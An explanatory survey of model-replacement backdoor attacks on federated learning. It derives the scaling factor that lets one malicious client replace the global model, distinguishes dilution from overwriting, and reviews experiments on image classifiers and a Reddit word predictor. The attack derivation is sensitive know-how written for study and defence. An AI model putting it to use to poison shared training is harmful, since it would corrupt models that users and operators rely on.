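# Model-replacement backdoor attacks in federated learning: scaling, dilution and persistence

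## What are federated learning and a backdoor in it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be phones or organisations such as hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model without receiving the raw data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) listed products that already used the method, including Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's recogniser for the phrase "Hey Siri".

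The server does not verify how a client arrived at its changes, so an attacker can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour added to the model during training that appears only on inputs the attacker picked. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model-replacement attack, in which a client enlarges its changes so that the merged model becomes one of the attacker's choosing. The preprint appeared in July 2018, and the peer-reviewed version (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) appeared in August 2020 at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference.

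### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks a sample of eligible clients, which download the current model, train it on local data and return the result. The server then combines the results into a new model. Phones typically check in with the server only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. For phone applications, Avent and colleagues give typical sizes of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population of a million to ten billion. The model needs roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds to converge, meaning that further training barely improves it.

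A model, for this purpose, is a long list of numbers (its weights), so one can add and subtract models entry by entry. In the notation of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server combines the returned models by this rule, with the sum running over the m clients of the round:

G^{t+1} = G^t + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G^t)

- G^t is the global model, the shared model at the start of round t, and G^{t+1} is the one that follows it.
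- L_i is the model that client i returns after starting from G^t. The difference L_i − G^t is that client's update.
- n is the number of clients in the whole system and m the number that the server selects for the round.
- η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves.

Dividing by n looks odd when only m clients contribute, but η can make up for it. If η = n/m, then η/n = 1/m and the rule becomes

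G^{t+1} = G^t + (1/m) Σ L_i − (1/m) · m · G^t = (1/m) Σ L_i

When η = n/m, the old global model cancels out and the new one is the plain average of the returned models. With a smaller η, the global model moves only a fraction ηm/n of the way towards that average.

The two main experiments Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran in 2018 differed in how far each round moved the global model. For image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, they used 100 clients, ten per round and η = 1, so each round moved the model a tenth of the way. For next-word prediction on Reddit posts, they used 83,293 clients, 100 per round and η = 800, which moved it about 96% of the way.

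Conventions also differ between papers. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these attacks, applies η to the average, so η = 1 gives the plain average. The 2018 CIFAR-10 setting would be η = 0.1 under this convention. Some versions of the rule also weight each client by how much data it holds, as in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020). Many attack papers leave the weights out. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) explains that this is because an attacker could use them to inflate its own contribution.

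### Uneven data, hidden updates and continued training

Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are usually non-IID, because one person's messages are not a random sample of everybody's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by dividing the 50,000 training images among clients in random, uneven class proportions. Their Reddit data were already divided by user, and they treated each user with 150 to 500 posts as a client. Models trained on small, unbalanced datasets tend to overfit and drift away from the global model and from each other, and averaging balances the drift out. Because of this drift, even an honest client, one that trains as instructed on its own correctly labelled data, can send an unusual update, so an unusual update alone is weak evidence of an attack.

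An update can leak information about the data used to compute it, so many designs use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This also stops the server from tracing a bad update to its sender, which limits the available defences. The literature does not treat secure aggregation as universal. Wang and colleagues write that some systems use it, while Dao and colleagues assume that the server sees each update in full.

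Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that clients keep updating a converged model throughout its deployment, so an attacker always has another chance of being selected. This assumption suits a keyboard that has to keep up with new words, but it fits less well with the workflow in Avent and colleagues. There, an engineer decides when to stop training, usually after one to ten days, and users get the model only after quality checks and a staged rollout. Phones download the intermediate models only to train them, not to make live predictions. Under that workflow, a backdoor has to be present in the version the engineer ships.

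### Kinds of backdoor and how researchers measure them

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, classifies backdoors as targeted poisoning, in which the corrupted model performs well on its main task and misbehaves only under specific conditions. Main-task accuracy measures how well the model performs the task it is meant to learn. Backdoor accuracy, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. The attacker wants high backdoor accuracy while keeping main-task accuracy the same as it would have been without the attack.

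Backdoor accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline from a model that has no working backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the target label was "bird", and such a model still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds. Dao and colleagues found a much higher baseline on CIFAR-10. Triggers that the attacker had optimised against the model achieved up to 60% attack success on a clean model, before any client had sent a poisoned update.

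Backdoor test sets can also be narrow. For their car backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures kept out of the attacker's training data. Backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy are not directly comparable. Word predictors in their setting reach at most about 20% accuracy on ordinary text, yet the same model can complete a trigger sentence with the attacker's word every time.

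Backdoors differ in the inputs that trigger them. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature of unaltered inputs. For example, a classifier might label green cars as birds. A pixel-pattern backdoor responds to a special pattern that the attacker adds to a digital image, so that the model labels any image with the pattern as a bird. The attacker therefore needs access both during training and when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reasonably consider this kind weaker, because someone who can edit inputs while the model is in use could often fool an untouched model with an adversarial example, an input with small changes computed to cause an error.

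Wang and colleagues introduced edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs, defined as those whose probability under the normal data distribution is above zero but no greater than some small p. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in the dataset, as "truck". As with semantic backdoors, nobody alters the pictures, so an edge-case backdoor is in effect a semantic backdoor that targets inputs for which there is little honest data.

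CIFAR-10 has only 30 images of green cars, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues split the data so that no honest client trained on any of them. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun (2019) allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. This setup is harder for the attacker and probably more realistic for any feature that occurs in ordinary life.

### What the attacker controls

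The attacker in the 2018 paper controls one or a few clients, such as phones on which malware has compromised the learning software. On those clients, it controls the training data, the training procedure (including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data) and the weights sent back to the server, and it can change all of these from round to round. It cannot control how the server combines updates or what the honest clients do. *FAROS* (2026) still makes the same assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot control.

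Beyond this core, assumptions about the attacker vary. The attacker in *FAROS* knows the server's aggregation rule, while the attacker in Dao and colleagues does not. Dao and colleagues also give their attacker 10% of all clients, which is ten clients on CIFAR-10 but 355 on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 3,550 clients. 355 clients is arguably more than "a few".

In the original work, Bagdasaryan and colleagues set a low bar for success. They count an attack as successful if it sometimes works and the global model then shows high backdoor accuracy for at least one round. They compare this to other security holes, which are dangerous even if attackers cannot exploit them every time. The comparison is reasonable if users run the model while training continues. If the model is released separately, a single bad round would matter only if the engineer happened to release that round's model.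 Their backdoors often lasted much longer than one round.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes: in data poisoning it alters only the training examples and leaves the prescribed training as it is, while in model poisoning it interferes with the training itself or with the weights it submits. Model poisoning is at least as strong, because the attacker can submit any update that data poisoning could produce, as well as others. Model replacement is a form of model poisoning, because the attacker multiplies its update before sending it. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (November 2018) also multiplies the malicious update by a constant factor.

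Bagdasaryan and colleagues used data poisoning as their baseline, and in a single round it failed to plant the backdoor. Wang and colleagues later showed that data poisoning alone can plant some backdoors, given edge-case inputs and enough rounds.

Attacks also differ in how many rounds the attacker takes part in. A single-shot attack happens in one round, a few-shot attack in a limited number of rounds, and a repeated attack whenever the server selects a compromised client. Papers use these terms loosely too. In the single-shot runs of the 2018 paper, one malicious client acts in one round, whereas Dao and colleagues put all the malicious clients into the same round, which makes the attack considerably stronger. They call attacks within a limited window multi-shot, and their window is 300 rounds long, so the number of rounds isn't necessarily small. Wang and colleagues also ran a fixed-frequency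 version, in which the attacker takes part at regular intervals, such as once every ten rounds. A real attacker could not count on that, because the server chooses the clients.

### Dilution and overwriting

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the poor results of plain data poisoning to two different processes: averaging cancels most of the backdoored model's contribution, and the global model quickly forgets the backdoor.

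Dilution happens in the round when the attacker sends its update. If the server takes a plain average of ten models, a poisoned update of ordinary size enters the global model at a tenth of its strength, alongside nine honest updates unrelated to the backdoor.

Overwriting happens afterwards, when honest clients train the poisoned global model on their own data and shift the weights that carry the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (2022) illustrates this with a single weight. The attacker sets the weight to the desired value and then stops participating. Any later honest update may push the weight back, so the chance that the attacker's value remains falls with every round.

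Many papers use "dilution" both for the weakening of a poisoned update when it is averaged with others in the same round and for the overwriting of a backdoor by later updates. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors as "diluted by subsequent benign updates", which is overwriting, and describes the effect within the round as aggregation diminishing the malicious impact. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which the malicious clients leave after 400 rounds and the backdoor persists for more than 1,000 further rounds. The paper attributes this to robustness against "dilution by honest updates", although there are no poisoned updates to dilute after the malicious clients leave.

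It is clearer to call the weakening of the backdoor within the attack round "dilution" and its weakening in later rounds "overwriting", because fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. In the single-shot experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, enlarging the update overcame dilution almost entirely, and backdoor accuracy jumped to nearly 100% in the attack round. It then gradually declined over the following rounds, in which only honest clients took part.

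## Why does averaging weaken a poisoned update, and how does scaling undo that?

Dilution follows directly from the averaging rule. Suppose that an attacker controls one of the m clients in a round and has trained a backdoored model X, which is the model it wants the global model to become. Write H for the sum of the updates from the other m − 1 clients, all of them honest. If the attacker simply returns X, its update is X − G^t and the server computes

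G^{t+1} = G^t + (η/n)(X − G^t) + (η/n) H

The attacker's term moves the global model η/n of the way from G^t to X. This fraction is 1/100 in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and 800/83,293, or slightly less than 1/100, in their Reddit experiment. Under plain averaging, where η = n/m, the fraction is 1/m.

Covering 1% of the distance to X usually produces no backdoor accuracy at all, rather than 1%. An image classifier scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score, so it labels a green car a "bird" only once the score for "bird" exceeds the score for "car". Making 1% of the necessary change in the weights normally doesn't change which score is highest. Meanwhile, the honest clients' updates move the same weights for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

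This protection is a by-product of averaging, and other ways of distributing training lack it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the unscaled attack works immediately against synchronised stochastic gradient descent, in which the server applies participants' updates directly to the shared model.

### Solving for the attacker's submission

The attacker can return any list of numbers as its model, so it can solve for the submission, L̃, that would make the next global model equal to X.

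1. Put X in the place of G^{t+1} in the server's rule: X = G^t + (η/n)[(L̃ − G^t) + H].
2. Subtract G^t from both sides and multiply by n/η: (n/η)(X − G^t) = (L̃ − G^t) + H.
3. Solve for the submission: L̃ = G^t + (n/η)(X − G^t) − H.
4. Drop H: L̃ ≈ γ(X − G^t) + G^t, with γ = n/η.

The first three steps are exact. The fourth introduces an approximation, which the attacker can hardly avoid because H depends on the updates that honest clients send in the same round, and the attacker does not see them. The attacker multiplies its own update by γ, the scaling factor, which some papers call the boost.

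Papers justify dropping H in slightly different ways. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the honest updates roughly cancel when added together, which happens as the global model converges. Wang and colleagues assume each honest client returns almost exactly the model it received, and Sun likewise assumes the honest updates are small. Cancellation is the weaker assumption, because large updates in unrelated directions can still add up to little.

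Putting the approximate submission back into the server's rule shows how large the error is:

G^{t+1} = X + (η/n) H

The global model therefore equals X plus the combined update that the honest clients would have produced without the attack. How far that update moves the model from X depends on the stage of training.

Suppose the model is a single weight, with G^t = 0, X = 1 and n/η = 100, and the honest updates cancel. If the attacker returns 1, its update is 1, the server divides that by 100, and the weight moves to 0.01. If the attacker returns 100, its update is 100, the server divides that by 100, and the weight moves to 1. If the honest updates add up to 0.2 instead, the weight ends at 0.012 without scaling and at 1.002 with it. Scaling raises the attacker's contribution from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the honest contribution at 0.002.

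The attacker multiplies its update, not its whole model, though the two are the same in the example because G^t is zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write loosely of scaling up the weights of X. Suppose instead that G^t = 0.5 and X = 0.6, so the update is 0.1. The correct submission is 0.5 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.5, and averaging gives 0.5 + 10/100 = 0.6. If the attacker multiplied the model itself, it would submit 60, and the weight would end at 1.095 instead of 0.6.

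Scaling carries both the backdoor and the rest of X into the global model at full strength, including quirks that averaging would otherwise have balanced out. The attack can therefore preserve main-task accuracy only if X is itself good at the main task, so the attacker starts training from G^t and mixes correctly labelled examples with the backdoored ones.

The derivation also assumes one attacker per round. If two clients each submit the fully scaled update, the global model moves twice the distance from G^t to X, and the weight in the one-weight example becomes 2. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, like Sun, avoid this by having the attackers in a round divide a single scaled update between them. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) re-ran the attack of Liu and colleagues in a setting where several malicious clients could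 be active at once. When each performed a full replacement, exploding gradients (training steps that grow out of control) were very likely, and training could not continue. They then divided the scaling factor by the number of malicious clients active in the round.

### Three formulas for the same factor

The literature contains at least three expressions for the factor that achieves full replacement, which differ only because the papers write the server's rule differently. *PFATTACK* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form: if the server multiplies the attacker's update by a weight w before adding it to the global model, the attacker needs a factor of 1/w.

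In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' setup, the server multiplies every update by η/n, so the attacker's scaling factor is n/η. Sun's server weights clients by how much data they hold and then applies a learning rate. Wang and colleagues also weight by data but omit the learning rate, which is the same as setting it to 1. Bagdasaryan's n is the number of clients, while Sun's n_k and Wang's n_i are the number of training examples held by one client. n_S is the total number of examples held by the selected clients, which Sun writes as Σn_k.

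| Source | Weight on the attacker's update | Factor for full replacement | Plain averaging, equal datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | η/n | n/η | m, since η = n/m |
| Sun | η n_k / Σn_k | Σn_k / (η n_k) | m, since η = 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | n_i / n_S | n_S / n_i | m |

When the server takes a plain average and all clients hold equally large datasets, each formula for the scaling factor reduces to the number of clients in the round. Sun selected 30 clients per round with a server learning rate of 1, so the factor was about 30. This matches the paper's figures, where an update of length 3 after boosting corresponds to one of length 0.1 before it.

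When clients hold datasets of different sizes, the two formulas give different scaling factors. If ten selected clients hold 5,000 examples in total, data weighting requires a factor of 10 for an attacker with 500 examples, 20 for one with 250, and 5 for one with 1,000. Equal weighting requires a factor of 10 however many examples the attacker holds. Dao and colleagues found that backdoor papers are split between the two versions even when they all name plain federated averaging as their baseline, so a paper's scaling factor is hard to interpret without knowing its averaging rule.

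The attacker also needs different information for each formula: the size of the whole system and the server's learning rate for n/η, and the total number of examples held by the selected clients for n_S/n_i. That total changes from round to round as the server selects different clients. Wang and colleagues list near-perfect knowledge of such parameters as one of the conditions for model replacement. This is a fair objection to the exact version of the attack, although a factor somewhat below n/η can also work.

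Some of the remaining disagreement comes from errors and loose wording:

- Lachnit and Karame report that DarkFed, a backdoor attack designed for attackers without real task data, divides the sum of updates by the number of all clients instead of the number selected. They trace this to a mistake in the original federated averaging paper, which a later revision corrected. With 100 clients and ten per round, the mistake raises the factor for full replacement from 10 to 100.
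- Liu and colleagues print the server's rule with n/η in front of the sum where η/n belongs. With η = n/m, the printed version would multiply the sum of updates by m when it should divide by m. The factor they derive from it, n/η, is nevertheless the right one.
- *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, gives the factor as n/η and describes n as "the number of participants". A reader could take that to mean either everyone in the system or everyone in the round. In the 2018 notation it means everyone in the system.

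### Why both 2018 experiments used a factor of 100

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled the poisoned update by 100, although the server selected only ten clients per round. With n = 100 and η = 1, the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way to the average. A factor of 10 would have offset the nine other clients but not the small server step, so the global model would have moved only a tenth of the distance to X.

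One can separate the two effects by writing the factor as

n/η = m × n/(ηm)

The first term is the number of clients sharing the round. The second corrects for a server that moves only part of the way to the average, and it equals 1 under plain averaging. The product is 10 × 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 × 1.04 for Reddit, where 83,293/(800 × 100) is about 1.04. The two experiments therefore need nearly the same scaling for different reasons. On CIFAR-10, one factor of ten offsets the other nine clients and the other offsets the server's partial step, while on Reddit almost all of the scaling offsets the other 99 clients.

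The Reddit factor should strictly be 104, not 100. The paper's introduction rounds the number of clients to 80,000, and 80,000/800 is 100. Using 100 slightly lowers the replacement fraction, ρ = γη/n, which is the share of the distance from G^t to X that the attack covers in one round. This fraction was 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.96 on Reddit. Without scaling, γ = 1 and ρ is about 0.01 on both.

According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, tasks such as CIFAR-10 need a low server learning rate η to converge, whereas a system with very many users needs a high one for the local models to have any effect on the global model. They also state that their attack performs equally well regardless of m, the number of participants per round, while plain data poisoning becomes much less effective as m grows. The algebra supports the claim about their attack as long as n/η stays fixed, but under plain averaging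 a larger round requires a proportionally larger scaling factor.

### The single-shot experiments

In their single-shot runs on both tasks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues plotted the global model's accuracy from five rounds before the attack to 95 rounds after it.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a small version of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, with 2.7 million weights. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature as birds. The researchers tried three features, each of which appears in only a few CIFAR-10 pictures: green paint (30 pictures), racing stripes (21), and a wall with vertical stripes in the background (12). They set aside three pictures of each for testing, which left the attacker 27, 18 or 9 for teaching the backdoor. The attacker also trained on 640 ordinary images, as many as any other client.

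The Reddit model was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with 10 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The researchers trained it on posts from November 2017, with an average of 247 posts per client, and measured main-task accuracy on 5,034 posts from the previous month. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as following "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Ordinary training scores the model's prediction at every word, but the attacker scored only the last word of the trigger sentence, so X stayed close to G^t in everything except the backdoor.

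On both tasks, backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100% as soon as the server averaged in the malicious update, and main-task accuracy did not fall. This fits the derivation, since a global model that has become X has X's backdoor and main-task accuracy. The unscaled data-poisoning baseline failed. With scaling, even a trigger that the researchers considered poor, the common phrase "like driving" followed by the rarer word "Jeep", was implanted on the first attempt.

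One submission can also carry several backdoors. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained X on ten trigger sentences together, the global model reached at least 90% accuracy on each immediately after replacement, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The additional backdoors made the update larger. Because replacement transfers the whole of X, the number of backdoors is limited by the network's capacity and the attacker's training rather than by averaging.

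Model replacement also succeeded when the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a pixel-pattern backdoor. Under data poisoning alone, backdoor accuracy stayed at the chance level of 10%, so the unscaled update had no measurable effect. But the successful attack needed far more data than the semantic ones. With fewer than about 20,000 ordinary images, X overfitted and labelled most inputs as birds. Those 20,000 images are two fifths of the CIFAR-10 training set, and a single compromised phone would be unlikely to hold a comparable share of a real system's data.

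These comparisons set a complete attack against plain data poisoning, so they may not isolate the effect of the multiplication. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, came closer to doing so. They ran a single-shot attack with one adversary against a converged model, with ten of 100 clients selected per round, and compared γ = 1 with γ = 100 for eight pixel patterns on four image datasets. The average backdoor accuracies were:

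| Dataset | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.68% | 99.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.69% | 99.82% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.35% | 98.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.07% | 99.70% |

The unscaled CIFAR-10 figure is below the 10% of the 2018 test, probably because Nguyen and colleagues left out test images that already belonged to the target class. The results at γ = 100 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are identical for all eight patterns, which looks like a copying error in one of the rows. The printed server learning rate is 0.01, and at that rate the paper's formula requires a factor of at least 1,000 for full replacement, so the experiment may have used a different rate. The main contrast still holds, because it is just as large on the two datasets whose figures are not in doubt, but it is uncertain how much of the global model was replaced.

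Dao and colleagues also obtained high success rates with scaled single-shot attacks under plain averaging, 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence about dilution than it appears, because all ten compromised clients attacked in the same round. Each round included only ten clients, so there may have been no honest updates to dilute the attack.

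## What happens when the scaling factor is too small or too large?

Full replacement needs γ = n/η, but an attacker can multiply its update by any number. With a general γ, the server's rule becomes

G^{t+1} = G^t + ρ(X − G^t) + (η/n) H, with ρ = γη/n

H is the sum of the honest updates, and ρ is the replacement fraction. The scaling factor γ appears only in ρ, so for a given H, the honest clients move the model by the same amount whatever γ the attacker picks.

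In the one-weight example, where G^t = 0, X = 1, n/η = 100 and the honest updates cancel, three choices of γ give these results:

| γ | ρ | New weight | Where the global model lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Halfway to X |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | At X |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | As far beyond X as G^t was short of it |

Subtracting X from both sides of the rule gives the size of the miss:

G^{t+1} − X = (ρ − 1)(X − G^t) + (η/n) H

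Apart from the honest term, half the correct scaling factor (ρ = 0.5) leaves the global model short of X by half the distance between G^t and X, and twice the correct factor (ρ = 2) overshoots X by the whole distance. At ρ = 0.5 the global model is a blend of G^t and X. If the attacker has trained X properly, both models perform the main task well, and a blend of two models this close usually does too. At ρ = 2 the global model lands at a point where nobody has trained or tested a model, and every difference between X and G^t is doubled, including accidental ones that come from the attacker's small dataset.

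### Partial replacement

A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so backdoor accuracy does not rise in proportion to ρ. Suppose that for one picture of a green car, G^t scores "bird" 4 points below "car", while X scores it 4 points above. If scores changed linearly with ρ, the lead of "bird" would be −4 + 8ρ, and the output would change from "car" to "bird" once ρ passed 0.5. If the attacker had trained X until "bird" led by 12 points, the lead would be −4 + 16ρ, and the output would change once ρ passed 0.25.

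Scores in a real network don't change linearly, but each test picture still has its own flipping point. Backdoor accuracy is roughly the share of pictures whose flipping point is below the current ρ, so it can stay near zero for small ρ and then climb steeply well before full replacement.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied γ on the word-prediction task, where n/η was about 100. Backdoor accuracy reached 100% at γ = 100 and was already high at smaller factors. They found that factors well above 100 did not break the global model's accuracy, and inferred that an attacker has room to experiment. The sweep covers only this task, which is a favourable one. Nguyen and colleagues compared only γ = 1 and γ = 100 on their image datasets, so their results don't show what happens between those values.

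In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) varied the scaling factor γ on four datasets. In their distributed backdoor attack, several attackers each teach the model one part of a pixel pattern, usually in separate rounds, and the researchers then test the model with the whole pattern. The server selected ten clients per round and moved a tenth of the way to their average, so each update had a weight of 0.01 and γ = 100 corresponds to ρ = 1. On CIFAR-10, once γ exceeded 40 (ρ = 0.4), backdoor accuracy was above 90% and barely changed, although larger factors still made the backdoor last longer. On a dataset of consumer loans, the backdoor was so easy to plant that the researchers used γ = 30 for most of their other tests.

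These fractions apply to each attacker separately. If four attackers in turn each covered 0.4 of the remaining distance to the same X, and honest clients undid nothing in between, the attackers would together cover 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, of the distance. This is only a rough guide, because the real attackers trained different models for different parts of the pattern. But since their updates could add up, the CIFAR-10 result does not show that a single update at ρ = 0.4 would have been enough. The word-prediction sweep is better evidence for partial replacement, because it used one attacker in one round.

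### The length of the scaled update

The main cost of scaling is that it makes the submission conspicuous. The length of an update (its L2 norm) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so multiplying every entry by γ multiplies the length by γ:

‖L̃ − G^t‖ = γ ‖X − G^t‖

The direction of the update stays the same. A server that caps the length of updates therefore also caps γ for any given X.

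The length of the update an attacker must submit depends on how much the attacker has to change the model, and some backdoors require much smaller changes than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues started with the trigger "pasta from Astoria is" and the target word "delicious". They then replaced the last trigger word or the target with more or less common words, and recorded the length of the update that achieved high backdoor accuracy. They used γ = 80, so dividing by 80 gives the length before scaling. Word counts come from the Reddit dataset.

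| Last trigger word (count) | Target word (count) | Length at γ = 80 | Length before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is (8.6 million) | palatable (1,000) | 89.5 | 1.12 |
| is (8.6 million) | delicious (11,000) | 53.3 | 0.67 |
| looks (250,000) | delicious (11,000) | 45.7 | 0.57 |
| is (8.6 million) | amazing (1.1 million) | 37.3 | 0.47 |
| tastes (11,000) | delicious (11,000) | 26.7 | 0.33 |

The changes before scaling are tiny. The word predictor has 10 million weights, so a change of length 0.67 spread evenly over them would move each by about 0.0002. Almost all of the submission's length comes from scaling.

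The researchers explain the pattern with Bayes' rule, treating the trigger as the prior and the target as the posterior. On this account, a backdoor is easier to plant when the trigger is rare or the target is common. The three rows that begin with "is" fit this well, but the changes of trigger word fit less well. Replacing "is" with "looks", which is about 34 times rarer, shortens the update only from 53.3 to 45.7, while replacing "looks" with "tastes", which is about 23 times rarer than "looks", shortens it from 45.7 to 26.7. Meaning probably matters as well as frequency, since a model trained on ordinary English is already somewhat likely to predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria tastes". We can't separate the two effects using five variants of one sentence.

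Adding backdoors also lengthens the update. In the test that planted ten trigger sentences at once, the attacker trained X until it reached 95% accuracy on every sentence, which took longer than training for one. The scaling factor was the same as for a single backdoor, so the update was longer because X was farther from G^t. Main-task accuracy barely fell, so the longer update was almost the only drawback of the additional backdoors for the attacker.

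Scaling also changes how well the submitted model performs on its own. The submission L̃ lies γ times as far from G^t as X does, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that submissions with a smaller γ were more accurate on the main task. This matters only if the server tests individual submissions, because users receive the combined model.

### When scaling damages the main task

Several later studies found that scaling harmed the main task, sometimes severely. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how uneven client data affect backdoors, Zawad, Ali and colleagues left updates unscaled in most experiments. When they applied factors of 5 and 10 in one experiment, attack success rose only slightly and main-task accuracy fell.

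Although both factors are far below 100, the result may not contradict the 2018 sweep, because half of the clients in each round of the study's main experiments were malicious. If the scaling test kept that setting, and if the server took a plain average and the attackers all aimed at roughly the same X, then their combined replacement fraction was 0.5 without scaling, 2.5 with a factor of 5 and 5 with a factor of 10. Scaling could then have added little backdoor accuracy and would have overshot X by a wide margin.

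Zawad and colleagues also describe the operation as scaling up the models' weights. If they multiplied whole models instead of updates, that would have done further damage. They conclude from this test that their findings carry over to model replacement, but the test may never have included a replacement in the 2018 sense, with a combined fraction near 1.

In the sweep by Xie and colleagues, accuracy fell in all three image networks, more steeply in the more complex ones, but not in the small three-layer network for the loan data. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, main-task accuracy in the attack round fell to 2.75% at γ = 110. The researchers attribute the steeper decline to scaling disturbing more weights in a complex network.

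The algebra suggests another cause, which is that X itself was probably poor at the main task. At γ = 110 the replacement fraction is 1.1, so the global model overshot X by only a tenth of the distance from the old global model to X. The honest updates had a weight of 0.01 each, too little to change the result much, so the new global model was close to X.

Another experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this reading. They varied the share of poisoned examples in the attackers' training batches, up to 100%. At 100%, the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet models had to relearn the main task from scratch, which took 90 and 40 rounds respectively. The MNIST model gave the attacker's target label for every input, so its backdoor accuracy was 100% and its main-task accuracy about 10%. In each case the attackers had submitted a bad X, and scaling transferred its faults to the global model.

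Liu and colleagues observed overshooting when they extended the distributed attack to 14 malicious clients, each with a different combination of trigger parts. As they raised the scaling factor γ, backdoor accuracy climbed, levelled off, and then dropped to 0% because the update had destabilised the model. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy also fell to 10%, the level of guessing. Over later rounds the model recovered and performed well on both tasks. Recovery took longer with larger factors, and they suspect that a large enough factor would ruin the model permanently.

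The word predictor tolerated large scaling factors much better than the image network, perhaps because its backdoor was so narrow. The attacker trained it to change only the last word of one sentence, and 94% of the model's weights belong to individual words, so most of them play no part in any given prediction. An image network applies the same filters to every picture, so exaggerating a change to those filters affects all classes. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

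*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest losses in main-task accuracy from a single attacker. The paper compares its own method, which plants the backdoor in a small set of rarely updated weights, with a baseline that plants it in the whole model. Under the baseline, main-task accuracy in the attack round changed by about 46.2% on face recognition and fell by about 21.3% on loan status prediction, both with non-IID client data. Losses were much smaller on two tasks with IID data, detecting retina disease and malicious comments.

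The baseline adds two techniques to the 2018 attack to make the backdoor last, one of which directly increases some weights. The researchers call it stronger than model replacement for that reason, but a stronger backdoor could also do more damage. In a separate test on the retina task, the two techniques reduced accuracy by less than one percent, so they probably don't explain a loss of 46.2%.

The way the face data were split is a better explanation. Each person's pictures all belonged to one of only ten clients, so the attacker had no pictures of most of the people the model was supposed to recognise. Further training on such data makes the model overfit to the few faces included and lose its ability to recognise the others. Even the researchers' own method, which changed under a fifth of the weights, lowered accuracy by about 21.4% on this task. The CIFAR-10 split in the 2018 paper was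 much milder. Class proportions varied between clients, but an attacker would normally have had examples of most classes.

The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Network | Client data | Attackers in one round | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Reddit | LSTM | One user's posts per client | 1 | Unaffected |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet18 | Uneven class proportions | 1 | Unaffected |
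| Xie and colleagues, loans | Three layers | Non-IID | 1 | Unaffected |
| Xie and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Non-IID | 1 | 2.75% at γ = 110 |
| Shi and colleagues, loans | Three layers | Non-IID | 1 | Down about 21.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, faces | VGG-Face-16 | Each person at one client only | 1 | Changed by about 46.2% |
| Zawad and colleagues, three datasets | Small image and text networks | Uneven to varying degrees | Half the round, if as in the main tests | Lower at factors of 5 and 10 |

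The two loan experiments show that network size alone cannot explain the loss of accuracy. Both used three-layer networks and non-IID data, and Shi and colleagues took the task from Xie and colleagues, yet one model lost no accuracy and the other lost about a fifth. The two groups trained their attackers differently. Xie and colleagues gave the attacker half the honest clients' learning rate, which keeps X near G^t, while Shi and colleagues' baseline deliberately strengthened the backdoor's weights after training. A larger distance between G^t and X could explain the gap, although the triggers also differed.

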